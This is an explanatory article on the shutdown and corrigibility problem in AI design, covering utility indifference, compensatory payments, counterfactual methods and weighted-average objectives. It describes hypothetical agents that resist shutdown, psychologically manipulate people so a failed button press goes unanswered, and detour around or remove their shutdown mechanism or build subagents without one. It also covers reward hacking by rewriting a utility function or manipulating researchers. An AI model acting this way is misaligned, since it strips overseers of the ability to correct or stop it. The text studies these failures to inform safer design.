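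*Forum digest* summarises a proposal by Armstrong that applies the same device to an oracle, a system that only answers questions. The oracle has a small chance of giving no output, and otherwise it predicts what would happen if it gave none. Its answers therefore do not affect the outcome it predicts.

### Planning for a button that doesn't work

Jessica Taylor, who also worked on the method described in the next part, raised two objections to the rare-failure design. Both arise because the agent plans for the very rare case in which people press the button and nothing happens.

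The first objection is that the agent will accept bad bets. Suppose it gains 1 unit of u from a bet if it never switches to v and loses 1,000 if it does. If the chance of a press is 0.1, the bet loses 99.1 units of u on average. The agent still accepts, because it counts a gain of 1 if nobody presses or if the process fails, and after a successful switch the payment credits it with the gain it would have had from a failure. If losing the bet also lowers E(v), the payment rises to compensate. *Double indifference is better indifference* concedes in its comments that the agent will take such bets at any odds, and adds that a pure u-maximiser would do the same. Soares and colleagues also warn that Armstrong's version makes agents act on what amount to false beliefs and take bad gambles.

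The second objection concerns how people behave. People who have pressed a button and seen it fail will try something else, such as cutting the power or blowing the agent up. Say that u comes to 10 if nobody presses and to 1 if people press, the process fails and they turn to other measures. With a 0.1 chance of a press, the agent's total is

0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 1 = 9.1.

The agent would give up as much as 0.9 to make sure that people do nothing after a failed press, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. It prepares as if every press were going to fail, though the true chance of failure may be one in ten billion. The figures also imply that it would give up as much as 0.9 to prevent the press, because that too would raise its total to 10. The device makes the agent indifferent to whether the process works once it has started, but not to whether people start it, unless they behave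 the same after a failed press as they would have without one. People could promise not to react to a failure, but Taylor thought relying on this was brittle and unrealistic.

*All the indifference designs* treats the second objection as the more serious and credits both Taylor and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, with clarifying it. The survey also says that designers would really like to compare a switch with a world in which people chose not to press the button. But people choose for reasons, so conditioning on their choice brings in everything connected with those reasons, including events that the agent can arrange. Conditioning on a random failure avoids this problem, but it leaves the agent facing people who wanted to stop it and couldn't.

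### Factoring out the button

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, which conditional reasoning had failed to do. In Judea Pearl's causal models, one can *intervene* on a variable, which means setting its value by hand while leaving its causes as they were. The agent could then maximise E(u | do(no press)), where "do" marks the intervention. The arm in the coin example gains nothing under this rule, because forcing the button to stay unpressed gives no evidence about how the coin landed. The rule nearly matches the rare-failure design, but according to a comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, the agent acts as if something would magically prevent the press rather than as if the button would fail.

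*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* uses interventions in a more general method, which Chris Olah devised and Taylor helped to formalise. Later posts call this method *factoring out* a variable. The agent should maximise some quantity while ignoring its influence through one channel, such as the button. To test a policy, we first calculate the probability that the button is pressed if the agent follows that policy. We then compare the policy with every alternative in a world where the button is pressed at random with that probability, whatever the agent does. The policy is optimal if no alternative does better in that world. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists, though it may have to be randomised.

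The resulting policy can be strange. In a game of ten steps, the agent can use each step to make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. People press the button once they see eight paperclips. If nobody presses it, the agent scores the number of paperclips, and if somebody does, it scores the number of steps it spends shut down. A participant in the discussion calculated an optimal policy in which the agent shuts down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise makes paperclips until somebody presses the button. The chance of a press is therefore 5/9. Treating that chance as fixed, the agent expects to score 5/9 · 10 = 50/9 from shutting down at once and 4/9 · 10 + 5/9 · 2 = 50/9 from making paperclips.

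Nobody presses the button of an agent that has already shut down, so the first course of action earns 0. The second always leads to a press and earns 2. The true expected score is 10/9, or about 1.1, while an agent that made seven paperclips and stopped would have scored 7.

The method also makes the agent ignore warnings. In another example from the same discussion, a fair coin is flipped, the agent makes a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and every other outcome is worth nothing. An agent that followed the coin would earn 2.5 on average. An agent that factors out the button always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average, because it treats the button's state as forced and so doesn't use the coin to predict it.

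Armstrong thought this was correct, since the coin matters only through the channel that the agent is meant to ignore. The participant who had proposed the example wanted the agent to treat signs that people are about to press the button as evidence that its goal is mistaken, and to begin shutting down safely, still without trying to influence the press. A broader worry of the same kind, raised on Arbital, is that an agent that cannot use the true correlation between the button and other events may assign almost no probability to the actual world.

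*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a version without interventions, which assumes that the button's state is independent of the agent's action. *All the indifference designs* concludes that this version has the same flaw as the 2015 formula. The agent can make a press, or the absence of one, less likely while making the outcome that goes with it much better, and its calculation does not account for the lower probability.

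Arbital shows that requiring the assumed probability of a press to match the true one doesn't help, because there may be no probability that fits. Suppose the asteroid has a 99% chance of striking and the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press. The agent plans to press if the asteroid strikes, which makes a press 99% likely. If it assumes 99% instead, it does better to press if the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely. If it then assumes 1%, it returns to the first plan.

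### At the button or before it

The designers must also choose when to measure E(u). Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much can depend on this choice. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI does not know exactly what a person values and treats the person's instructions as evidence of those values. Earlier work had found that such an AI has reason to obey a shutdown instruction. Carey asked what happens if its reward function contains an error.

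The example is a short decision tree. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows. With probability 0.1, the AI's reward function has a sign error that makes the AI score the risky path as 2 or 54 and take it whatever the person advises. There is therefore a 5% chance that a faulty AI takes the risky path when it is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the person's expected value. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, so that expected value is negative.

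Carey then adds a *button state*, a point on the risky path where the person can order a shutdown. The designers have hard-coded the AI to obey this order. The person can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI reaches the button state anyway. This strategy earns 1 from a correct AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can take a detour around the button state, it does, because the person might order a shutdown by mistake even with no reason to.

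A payment for shutting down might remove the motive for the detour. Carey tries a fixed reward of 100, and then a compensatory payment equal to what the AI would have expected to earn by carrying on, measured once it has reached the button state. With the compensatory payment, the faulty AI gets 54 in the bad case whether it shuts down or not.

| AI's reward for shutting down | AI's reward for the detour itself | What the faulty AI does | Best expected result for the person |
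|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Takes the detour | Negative |
| 100 | 0 | Shuts down, as does the correct AI | 0 |
| What it expects at the button state | −0.01 | Goes to the button state and shuts down | 0.9 |
| What it expects at the button state | +0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative |

With the compensatory payment, the AI expects 54 if it goes through the button state and either 53.99 or 54.01 if it goes around, so a difference of 0.01 decides its route. Carey considers a small gain from the detour just as realistic as a small loss, since the AI might find another use for the shutdown mechanism's materials or computing power. The payment makes the AI indifferent to shutdown at the button state, as intended, but the AI decides earlier whether to go there, and that decision depends only on u.

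Carey points out that the detour can also represent an AI removing its own ability to shut down, or building a subagent that lacks that ability. The AI will do either if it gains anything from doing so, because the payment gives it no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism or build it into subagents.

One could measure E(u) earlier, while the AI can still avoid the button, and make the payment for shutting down equal to what the AI would have earned by avoiding shutdown. In the last row of the table, that would raise the payment in the bad case from 54 to 54.01. If the AI expects the person to order a shutdown, the two routes are then worth exactly the same, and its reward function no longer determines which it takes. If the AI broke such ties by deferring to the person, there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. An agent that is always kept exactly indifferent faces a tie whenever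 its actions can change the probability of a shutdown, so it would have to defer on all of those decisions. Carey leaves the problem unresolved and asks for a system with at least a small incentive to keep its shutdown mechanism, which a payment that makes the two outcomes exactly equal cannot provide.

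## What goes wrong when the payment matches only the first objective?

Suppose the designers have settled what "no switch" means, and the payment makes every plan worth E(u) whether or not anybody presses the button. Then E(v) has no influence on the agent's decisions until somebody presses it. In the running example, the agent takes plan A, which leaves 2 for v, even when the chance of a press is nine in ten. Plan B would leave 8 for v and yield only 1 less of u.

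When the chance of a press is nine in ten, plan A is a bad choice for people who want the agent to pursue u until they press and v afterwards. If a unit of either objective is worth the same to them, plan A gives them 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8 on average, while B gives them 8.1 and C gives them 11.1. The loss of v under plan A doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the payment makes up for it in the agent's reward without giving people any v.

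### A walker who will not spare a second

An online commenter gave an example of the same behaviour, set in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge, and when he arrives he will receive £1 for every minute left until midnight. He carries a radio receiver, and Alice, who is out on her own errands, carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses the button, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. The device then uses his position and the traffic at that moment to calculate how long he would need to reach each place, and adds the difference to his payment or subtracts it. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

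Bob could take a route that passes close to both places by adding a minute to his trip, but he won't add even a second. Suppose he sets out at 10:00 and Alice, if she presses, does so at 10:20. The direct route to the bridge takes 40 minutes. The other route takes 41, but it brings him within 5 minutes of the cathedral by 10:20.

| Route | Reward if Alice doesn't press | Reward at the cathedral if she does | Payment | Total if she presses |
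|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | £80 | £70 | +£10 | £80 |
| Close to both places | £79 | £95 | −£16 | £79 |

The direct route is worth £1 more to Bob whether or not Alice presses, but if she does, it gets him to the cathedral at 10:50 instead of 10:25. He would choose it even if she had told him at the start that she was almost certain to press.

The commenter thought this design fully solved the narrow problem of changing an agent's objective at any moment without giving it a motive to control the button. That claim is fair, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky worked on corrigibility, had asked for more. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an online post that reprints their account, they wanted an agent that would leave the button intact, keep the code that carries out the switch, and install the same button on any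 robots it built.

### Why the agent lets the button break

Bob fails this wider test. Suppose the battery in his receiver is running low and buying a new one would take a minute. If the receiver died, he would walk to the bridge whatever Alice did and collect £80. Stopping to buy a battery would cost him £1 and gain him nothing, so he lets the old one die. He would do the same if the person who pays him applied the switch without his knowing, because he would then earn nothing for the cathedral and the payment would rise to £80.

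An agent with no compensatory reward does better here, because its score still depends on v. If it followed plan B with a 0.1 chance of a press, losing that ability would lower its expected score by 0.1 · 8 = 0.8, so it would give up as much as 0.8 to keep the switching code working. One-way compensation makes the agent indifferent to whether people press the button, but also to how well v turns out if they do.

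Soares and colleagues prove this for any pair of actions. If one action is better for u by ε and the other is better for v by δ after a press, the agent prefers the first, however small ε is and however large δ is. In their example, an agent about to start a construction project must write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could include code that brings the machines to a safe halt when people press the button. If this takes any extra time or computing power, the agent leaves the code out, even if v heavily penalises machines that keep running.

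This happens because the payment is E(u) − E(v). Leaving out the safe halt lowers E(v) by δ, so the payment rises by δ and cancels the loss. It also raises E(u) by ε, which increases the payment by another ε. The agent therefore expects to gain ε even if people shut it down. Arbital draws a rule of thumb from this, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", and concludes that an AI able to modify itself would not keep its shutdown function.

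Shutting down can be difficult, which makes the lack of preparation worse. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal comes when a building is half finished. Stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the building might require parts of the agent to stay active for days. An agent that expected an interruption could build in stages that are safe to abandon, but under one-way compensation it has no reason to do this if it slows the work.

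Sources disagree somewhat about how widely the failure to create corrigible subagents applies. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version of the method avoids it, but leads to the bad gambles. *Corrigibility thoughts I*, however, treats it as a problem for indifferent agents generally. It argues that, unless extra options can reduce expected utility, an AI must care at least a little about every utility function it might be given. The running example shows how an extra option can reduce expected utility when the AI lacks this concern. Suppose plan B is the only plan available until the agent discovers plan D, which yields 9.01 of u and no v. The agent switches to D to gain 0.01 of u. With a 0.1 chance of a press, people's expected utility then falls from 8.9 to about 8.1.

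Soares and colleagues attribute the problem to a conflict between two requirements: until the button is pressed, the agent should act exactly like a u-maximiser, and it should also preserve its shutdown behaviour. A true u-maximiser would give up that behaviour for the extra ε. Designers therefore have to decide how much u the agent should sacrifice to stay ready for v. Without a limit, the agent might use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later treated the preservation problem mathematically.

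### No interest in what people want

Before the switch, an agent under one-way compensation also gains nothing from learning about v, or about how likely people are to choose v, unless the information also helps with u. Bob could telephone Alice and ask whether she is likely to want him at the cathedral, but he won't if the call slows him down at all, because no answer could change his route.

This matters most when the first objective is a guess that people expect to correct. A commenter on Armstrong's *Double Corrigibility* (2016) argued that an AI should look for corrections to its values instead of being indifferent to them. The comment compared this to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must use some plays to find out which of several slot machines pays best. An agent under one-way compensation never takes an action just to learn which objective is better. This is one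 reason to use reference levels that follow the probability of a switch.

### Bets at any odds

An agent that ignores the switch when it plans also ignores it when it bets, so it accepts Taylor's bet of 1,000 against 1. The stake could be all the money and equipment the agent would need to pursue v, so after a switch it would have to start from nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term *effective disbelief* for acting as if an event could never happen, and they treat it as something designers may want. The simplest recipe gives the agent a fixed reward c whenever an event Z occurs. If the agent cannot influence the probability of Z, written z, a plan is worth

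z · c + (1 − z) · E(u | no Z).

The term z · c is the same for every plan, so the agent ranks plans by what they achieve when Z doesn't happen, as if it thought Z impossible. It will bet against Z at any odds, because its losses if Z happens don't change its reward. One-way compensation leads to the same betting, although its compensatory reward is not fixed.

A better formula may not help. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* claims that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy two conditions that both look desirable: sane choices between actions that leave the probability of shutdown the same, and a weak form of indifference to shutdown. Taylor's bet shows how such a conflict arises. A sensible agent would accept the bet if the chance of a switch were one in a million and refuse it if the chance were one half. But if the value of every plan doesn't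 depend on that chance, the agent must rank accepting and refusing in the same order at both probabilities, so it gets at least one case wrong. Giving v a fixed weight in the reference level would change which bets the agent gets wrong without removing the conflict.

### Matching the second objective instead

Indifference does not require T = E(u). The designers could instead add nothing to the agent's score after a switch and add a compensatory reward of E(v) − E(u) when no switch happens, which makes both outcomes worth E(v).

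| Plan | E(u) | E(v) | Payment if no switch happens | Value with or without a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −8 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 | −1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 12 | +9 | 12 |

The agent is still indifferent to the button, but it now picks plan C. It prepares for v as long as a press is possible, even though people have told it to pursue u. Under this rule, Bob would set out for the cathedral even though Alice had sent him to the bridge, and he would turn round at twenty past ten if she hadn't pressed the button.

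The other failures are also reversed. This agent would take any bet that it wins if it switches, and it would protect the code that lets it pursue v, because losing that code would lower E(v). If v rewards a safe shutdown, the agent might never start on the building, since a machine with nothing under way shuts down most cleanly. The reference level, not indifference to the button, determines how the agent divides its effort between the two objectives, so designers who choose one-way compensation also choose which objective the agent neglects.

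### When one-way compensation is the right choice

Sometimes people want this neglect. At the concert, the payment was meant to stop the robot from preparing for its bar work. People also want the detonator neglected, since they hope never to use it. One-way compensation also suits a v that needs no preparation, such as standing still for a minute, because plans then hardly differ in E(v).

The running example gives a rough test if we again assume that a unit of u and a unit of v are worth the same to people. Compared with plan B, plan A gives them 1 more of u if nobody presses and 6 less of v if somebody does. Plan A is better for them when 1 − p > 6p, which means the chance of a press, p, is below one in seven. Similarly, plan C is better than plan B when that chance is above three in five. When a press is unlikely, one-way compensation towards u therefore leads the agent to the plan people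 would have chosen, and the reversed version does so when a press is likely. In the wide range between these thresholds, people would want plan B, which the agent never chooses under either version. Symmetric compensation is an attempt to make the agent choose plans like B.

Ignoring a possible switch can be dangerous even when the switch is unlikely. If plan A left v at −1,000 instead of 2, because the agent had built machinery that nobody could stop, it would be the better plan for people only if the chance of a press were below about one in a thousand. Emergencies are rare, but v matters most in them, so we have to weigh the low chance of a switch against the damage that an unprepared agent could do.

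### Switching back and forth

Armstrong remarks in the online post *Indifference* (2019) that people are unlikely to get an agent's goals right in only two tries. The post sets out a formalism he developed with Henrik Åslund that allows a different change of objective on every turn and covers any number of agents.

With a single agent, the positions of the buttons, which the agent can see, determine which objective it should have on each turn. Its reward for a turn is based on the objective it held when it chose its action, one turn earlier. If the buttons have changed since then, it also receives the usual payment, E(old objective) − E(new objective), as a correction. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising the sum of these rewards and corrections always acts as if its present objective were permanent.

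The proof works backwards from the last turn, where there is no future to correct for and the agent does what is best for its present objective. One turn earlier, the agent knows that its objective may change before the end, but the correction cancels the effect of any such change on its total, so it can plan as if none were coming. The same step applies to each earlier turn, back to the start. As before, the expectations have to be finite.

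Bob's corrections add up over the evening. At twenty past ten, he is on the direct route when Alice presses, so he receives £10 and turns towards the cathedral. At twenty to eleven, he is 10 minutes from the cathedral and 40 from the bridge when Alice presses again. He receives another £30 and turns back. He reaches the bridge at twenty past eleven and earns £40 there, which brings his total to £80, the same as if he had walked straight to the bridge.

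While the agent pursues v, it neglects u in turn, even if people have told it that they will restore u tomorrow. Suppose an action would gain it 0.1 of v but cut what it could later achieve of u from 9 to 0. The agent takes the action, because the correction it receives when u is restored would make up the missing 9. A brief change of objective can therefore ruin the main task, even if people meant the change to be harmless.

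### Several agents

Compensating an agent for its own switch does not make it indifferent to other agents' switches. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) pointed out a related problem for agents that learn in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. These agents may learn from one another's interruptions as well as their own, and the existing definition of safe interruption, written for one learner, does not extend naturally to several.

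Armstrong illustrates the problem with two self-driving cars that will race on a tropical track but train on a cold one, where ice sometimes forms. If a car starts to skid, its controllers brake it remotely and replace its objective of winning with a constant reward of zero. They also compensate the car for this change so that it doesn't learn a cautious driving style that would be useless in the tropics. Car 2 later discovers that it can force Car 1 onto the ice.

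Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Without interference, Car 2 has a 40% chance of winning, but once the controllers brake Car 1, Car 2 is certain to win.

| Situation | Car 1 expects | Car 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither car forces the other onto the ice | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Controllers brake Car 1; each car gets compensation only for its own change | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 |
| Controllers brake Car 1; each car gets compensation for every change | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

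When each car is compensated only for its own change, Car 2 gains 0.6 by forcing Car 1 off the road. Car 1 loses nothing because of the compensation, so it doesn't try to avoid the ice, which makes it easier to attack. Car 1 eventually learns the same tactic and uses it on Car 2. The two cars' expectations add up to 1.6, although only one car can win the race, and the surplus is the reward for causing an interruption.

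Armstrong and Åslund's correction removes the surplus. Each agent's correction is the expected value of its old objective if every agent had kept its old objective and acted optimally for it, minus the expected value of its new objective if every agent acts optimally for its new one. Car 2's objective hasn't changed, but Car 1's new objective raises Car 2's expected value from 0.4 to 1, so Car 2's correction is −0.6. Neither car now gains by forcing either car onto or off the ice.

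The drawback is the neglect described above, on a larger scale. Each agent now acts as if no agent's objective would ever change. Suppose two robots are carrying a piano downstairs and people are likely to switch one of them off. The other robot won't prepare to hold the weight alone if preparing would slow the job down.

The correction also requires knowing the best policies for all the agents under both sets of objectives, but "best" has no single meaning when each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Armstrong leaves the definition open. One candidate is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. David Manheim objected in a comment on the post that the scheme seems to assume a unique optimum. For instance, two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. If one convention suits one robot better, the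 correction depends on which convention the designers assume.

Manheim also warned that agents joining later could break the indifference of existing agents. If a third car enters the race, for example, braking Car 1 might raise Car 2's chance of winning by only 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5. If the designers still subtract 0.6, Car 2 loses 0.4 overall whenever the controllers brake Car 1, so it has a reason to keep Car 1 away from the ice.

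The two also disagreed about what kind of failure the icy track represents. Manheim saw a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone aims at it, and asked how anyone would notice such interactions when they are less obvious than one car pushing another onto ice. Armstrong replied that the ordinary payment had worked as designed, by making each agent indifferent to its own interruption, and that designers have to build mutual indifference separately. His reply explains the failure but doesn't answer Manheim's practical question, since designers can only correct for the agents and changes of objective they have thought to include.

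## What if the payment aims at a weighted average of both objectives?

One-way compensation leads the agent to plan A and the reversed version leads it to plan C, because each takes the expected value of a single objective as its reference level. Designers can use any other level, T, if they pay the agent in both cases: T − E(u) if no switch happens and T − E(v) if one does. A plan is then worth

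(1 − p) · [E(u) + T − E(u)] + p · [E(v) + T − E(v)] = T.

The agent expects the weighted average T with or without a switch, so it has no motive to touch the button, and beforehand it chooses whichever plan has the highest T. The two payments differ by E(u) − E(v), the amount in Armstrong's 2017 formula, so indifference fixes the difference between the payments but not their individual sizes. If T = E(u), the payment without a switch is zero and the scheme is one-way compensation. If T = E(v), the payment after a switch is zero and the scheme is the reversed version.

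T can vary with the plan and the history, but it must be the same whether or not the switch happens. It also must not depend on any press probability that the agent can change, or the agent would have a reason to change that probability.

According to *Indifference utility functions*, a short online note, the payment in one-way compensation is only meant to make the agent act like a pure u-maximiser until the press. Adding T − E(u) when no switch happens keeps the agent indifferent but gives up that aim.

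Paying on both outcomes is more complicated. When nobody presses, the designers have to estimate how much v the agent would have achieved after a switch, so they have two unrealised outcomes to define. They also have to decide when "no switch" is final. If people will get a second chance to press, the agent expects the T of that later occasion instead of E(u), so the designers have to subtract that later T when they calculate the first payment.

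### Half of each

The simplest symmetric choice is a weighted average,

T = q · E(u) + (1 − q) · E(v),

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers fix in advance. With q = 1/2, the three plans look like this:

| Plan | E(u) | E(v) | Payment if no switch happens | Payment on a switch | Value with or without a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −4 | +4 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 8 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 8.5 |
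| C | 3 | 12 | +4.5 | −4.5 | 7.5 |

The agent picks plan B, as it does for any q between 2/5 and 6/7. It picks A when q is above that range and C when q is below it.

Factoring out the button with fixed weights is a closely related method. According to a comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, setting the weight on v to zero in that method gives ordinary utility indifference. With payments, the designers still have to calculate T separately for each history to limit how much the agent manages the news.

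The compensated agent uses the average only to choose its plan. Once it is settled which objective applies, the agent pursues only that one, unlike an agent that simply maximises ½u + ½v. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a *compound reward*, which weights several reward functions by events whose probability the agent cannot change. If the event is a fair coin toss that the agent never observes, the compound reward is a permanent half-and-half mixture, and pressing a button does not change it.

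Aiming at a weighted average removes some of the neglect described earlier. Bob's direct route is worth £80 at the bridge or £70 at the cathedral, an average of £75. The route close to both is worth £79 or £95, an average of £87, so he now spends the extra minute. The agent that controls heavy machinery also has a reason to write the code for a safe halt. If leaving the code out raises u by ε and lowers v by δ, the agent includes it whenever (1 − q) · δ is larger than q · ε.

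Giving v some weight protects the switching mechanism only if a broken mechanism lowers the estimate of v, which depends on how the designers define E(v). Suppose the battery in Bob's receiver is dying, and they define E(v) as what he would earn at the cathedral after Alice pressed. With a dead battery he would walk on to the bridge and earn nothing at the cathedral, so his average would be ½ · 80 + ½ · 0 = £40. Stopping to replace the battery takes a minute and reduces his earnings by £1 at either destination, so his average would be ½ · 79 + ½ · 69 = £74, and he stops. If they instead define E(v) as what he would earn if his destination had changed for any reason, a dead battery leaves his average at ½ · 80 + ½ · 70 = £75, and he doesn't stop.

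### What the agent gives up before the switch

An agent that aims at an average violates one of Armstrong's 2015 requirements, that it act purely for u before the switch. If the chance of a press is one in a hundred and people value a unit of each objective equally, plan A gives them 9.92 on average and plan B gives them 8.99, but an agent with equal weights chooses B. It also chooses B when a press is very likely, although plan C would then serve people better.

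At the concert, this drawback defeats the purpose of the payment. Suppose u is the door work and v is the bar work, with equal weights. Honest work at the door averages ½ · (−1/300) + ½ · 1/2, or about 0.25 per attendee. Giving everybody a wristband averages ½ · (−1/200) + ½ · 199/200, or 0.495, so the robot goes back to handing wristbands to teenagers. It works honestly only if q, the weight on u, is above 297/298, which is almost one-way compensation. Designers who want the agent to prepare for v have to accept every kind of preparation, including the kind that corrupts its work for u.

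The weights also don't respond to evidence. Bob still has no reason to telephone Alice, because no answer would change q. An agent with equal weights refuses a bet that gains 1 of u and risks 1,000 of v even when the chance of a switch is one in a million. It plans as if that chance were always one half. Basing the weights on the probability of a switch would fix this but create new incentives.

### The problem of units

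The average of 8.5 for plan B adds half of a quantity of u to half of a quantity of v, so it depends on the units of each. Doubling every number in v leaves the objective as it was but changes the average:

| Plan | E(u) | E(v), doubled | T with equal weights | T under one-way compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 16 | 12.5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 24 | 13.5 | 3 |

The agent now picks plan C, although the world and both objectives are unchanged. It still picks A under one-way compensation. Adding a constant to v doesn't change the agent's choice under either scheme, because it raises T by the same amount for every plan.

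The method of factoring out the button has the same dependence. In the coin example from the comments on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the agent always makes paperclips because a paperclip can earn 3 and a staple only 2. The commenter worked out that, for any pair of values, the agent always makes the object with the larger value. Counting each staple as 4 instead of 2 would therefore make the agent produce only staples.

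Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, considered an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions it ought to serve. They showed that weighting each function by the probability that it is the right one is an incomplete instruction, because the weighted average also depends on each function's scale, and only the product of probability and scale matters. They rescaled every function to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, multiplied each probability by the range of the original function, and divided by the total so that the results add up to 1. They called each result the function's *loudness*.

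For two objectives with weights q and 1 − q, the loudness of v is

(1 − q) · range of v / [q · range of u + (1 − q) · range of v].

Suppose the three plans include the best and worst outcomes for both objectives, so that u has a range of 7 and v has a range of 10. With equal weights, the loudness of v is 10/17, or about 0.59. Doubling v raises its range to 20 and its loudness to 20/27, or about 0.74. This shifts the balance between the objectives as much as changing q from 1/2 to 1/3 would, so the designers did not treat the objectives equally just by setting q = 1/2.

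Fallenstein and Stiennon warn that loudness doesn't measure how likely anything is, although it looks like a probability mathematically. Its value also depends on the choice to rescale from worst to best. They suggest that designers might as well choose the loudness directly instead of choosing probabilities and scales separately, since the agent's decisions depend only on the loudness.

Despite all this, there is a general argument for averaging. *A fungibility theorem*, an online article, presents a result that anyone with several values should maximise the expectation of a linear combination of them. The result is related to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining different people's preferences. Such results support the form of T but do not determine the weights. In the running example, none of the three plans is worse than another on both objectives,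 and each is best for some q, so the argument cannot rule out any of them.

### Ways of choosing a common scale

Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 keeps the choice of units from affecting the result, because doubling v also doubles its range. But it introduces the assumption that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally for both objectives, and it doesn't settle which outcomes to consider when finding the best and worst.

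Suppose the designers normalise u and v over only the plans available to the agent. Plan A then has a normalised score of 1 for u and 0 for v, and plan C has the reverse. With equal weights, the agent picks B. Suppose a plan F is added, with raw scores of −40 for u and 2 for v. Nobody would choose F, because it is far worse for u than any other plan and no better for v. But adding it widens the range of u from 7 to 50, which shrinks the differences between the other plans' normalised u scores, and the agent switches to C.

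The designers could count every conceivable outcome instead, which is closer to what Fallenstein and Stiennon do. Suppose the worst conceivable outcome scores 0 on both objectives, the best for u scores 10, and the best for v scores 1,000, far above what any available plan achieves. The differences in v between the plans then almost vanish.

| Outcomes that set the range | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
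| Plans A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | B |
| Plans A, B, C and F | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 | C |
| Every conceivable outcome, with a best v of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.16 | A |

All three rows use equal weights and the same figures for plans A, B and C. A range taken from the available plans also needs protection from the agent, because an agent that could add or remove an option like F could change its own weights. A range taken from all conceivable outcomes is harder to tamper with but may depend on outcomes that will never occur.

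Dividing each objective by its standard deviation (how widely the plans' scores spread around their average) reduces the influence of a single extreme score. But the result then depends on how finely someone has divided up the plans. Splitting plan C into ten nearly identical plans would shift both averages and both standard deviations.

Designers could avoid these rules by asking people directly how much u they would give up for a unit of v. This is the most sensible approach when u and v both stand in for something people want, as with a robot that carries boxes until somebody asks it to sweep the floor. It assumes that people can make the comparison and will do so consistently. Fallenstein and Stiennon cite William MacAskill's 2014 thesis on moral uncertainty, in which he argued that intuition often supports comparisons between different moral views, but they doubt that it always does.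 They add that the problem is worse when a machine infers somebody's preferences from behaviour, because behaviour shows how a person ranks gambles but not whether the preferences would be twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another. If the designers learned u and v this way, they would have to make up the exchange rate between them.

### Averaging over the objectives an agent will have

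The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses weighted averages differently in a draft on corrigible AI. He builds on Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is about choices that change what the chooser wants, such as choosing a career. Pettigrew recommends maximising a weighted average of one's present and future utilities. Goldstein applies this to an agent that may change its objective and calls the approach *utility aggregation*.

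In his example, an agent has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 under its objective u. It can keep u and make 500 more, or accept a new objective v and make 500 staples, each worth 10 under v. Keeping u is worth 1,000 under u and switching is worth only 500, so an agent that judges by u alone refuses. An aggregating agent scores each outcome by its present objective and the one it will have later, weighted equally.

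| Choice | Score by present objective | Score by later objective | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep u | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to v | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The agent accepts without any payment, and it is not indifferent, since it gains 1,750 by switching. Its choice also determines which objectives are averaged, because v counts only if the agent adopts it. Under symmetric compensation, both objectives count towards T whichever one the agent ends up with.

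Goldstein names two conditions for this to work in general. The *trust* condition is that the agent believes people will give it the objective they promise. If each choice leads to the intended objective only nine times in ten, the averages fall to 925 and 2,525, but the agent still accepts. The *sweetening* condition is that people offer an objective that assigns higher utility to work of similar difficulty. Goldstein suggests starting AIs with fairly "dull" utility functions to leave room for such an offer.

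The second condition is another form of the units problem. If each staple is worth 1, switching is worth (500 + 500)/2 = 500 and the agent would refuse. It accepts only if each staple is worth more than 3. The agent's willingness to be corrected therefore depends on a scale unrelated to whether people want staples.

Sweetening also gives the agent an unwelcome incentive to get its utility function rewritten. If it can raise the value of a paperclip from 1 to 10 by rewriting the function itself, it gains more from doing that than from making paperclips. If only the researchers can rewrite the function, it gains by manipulating them. Goldstein treats this as a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing the work the score was meant to measure, and offers two remedies.

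### Penalising sweetened objectives

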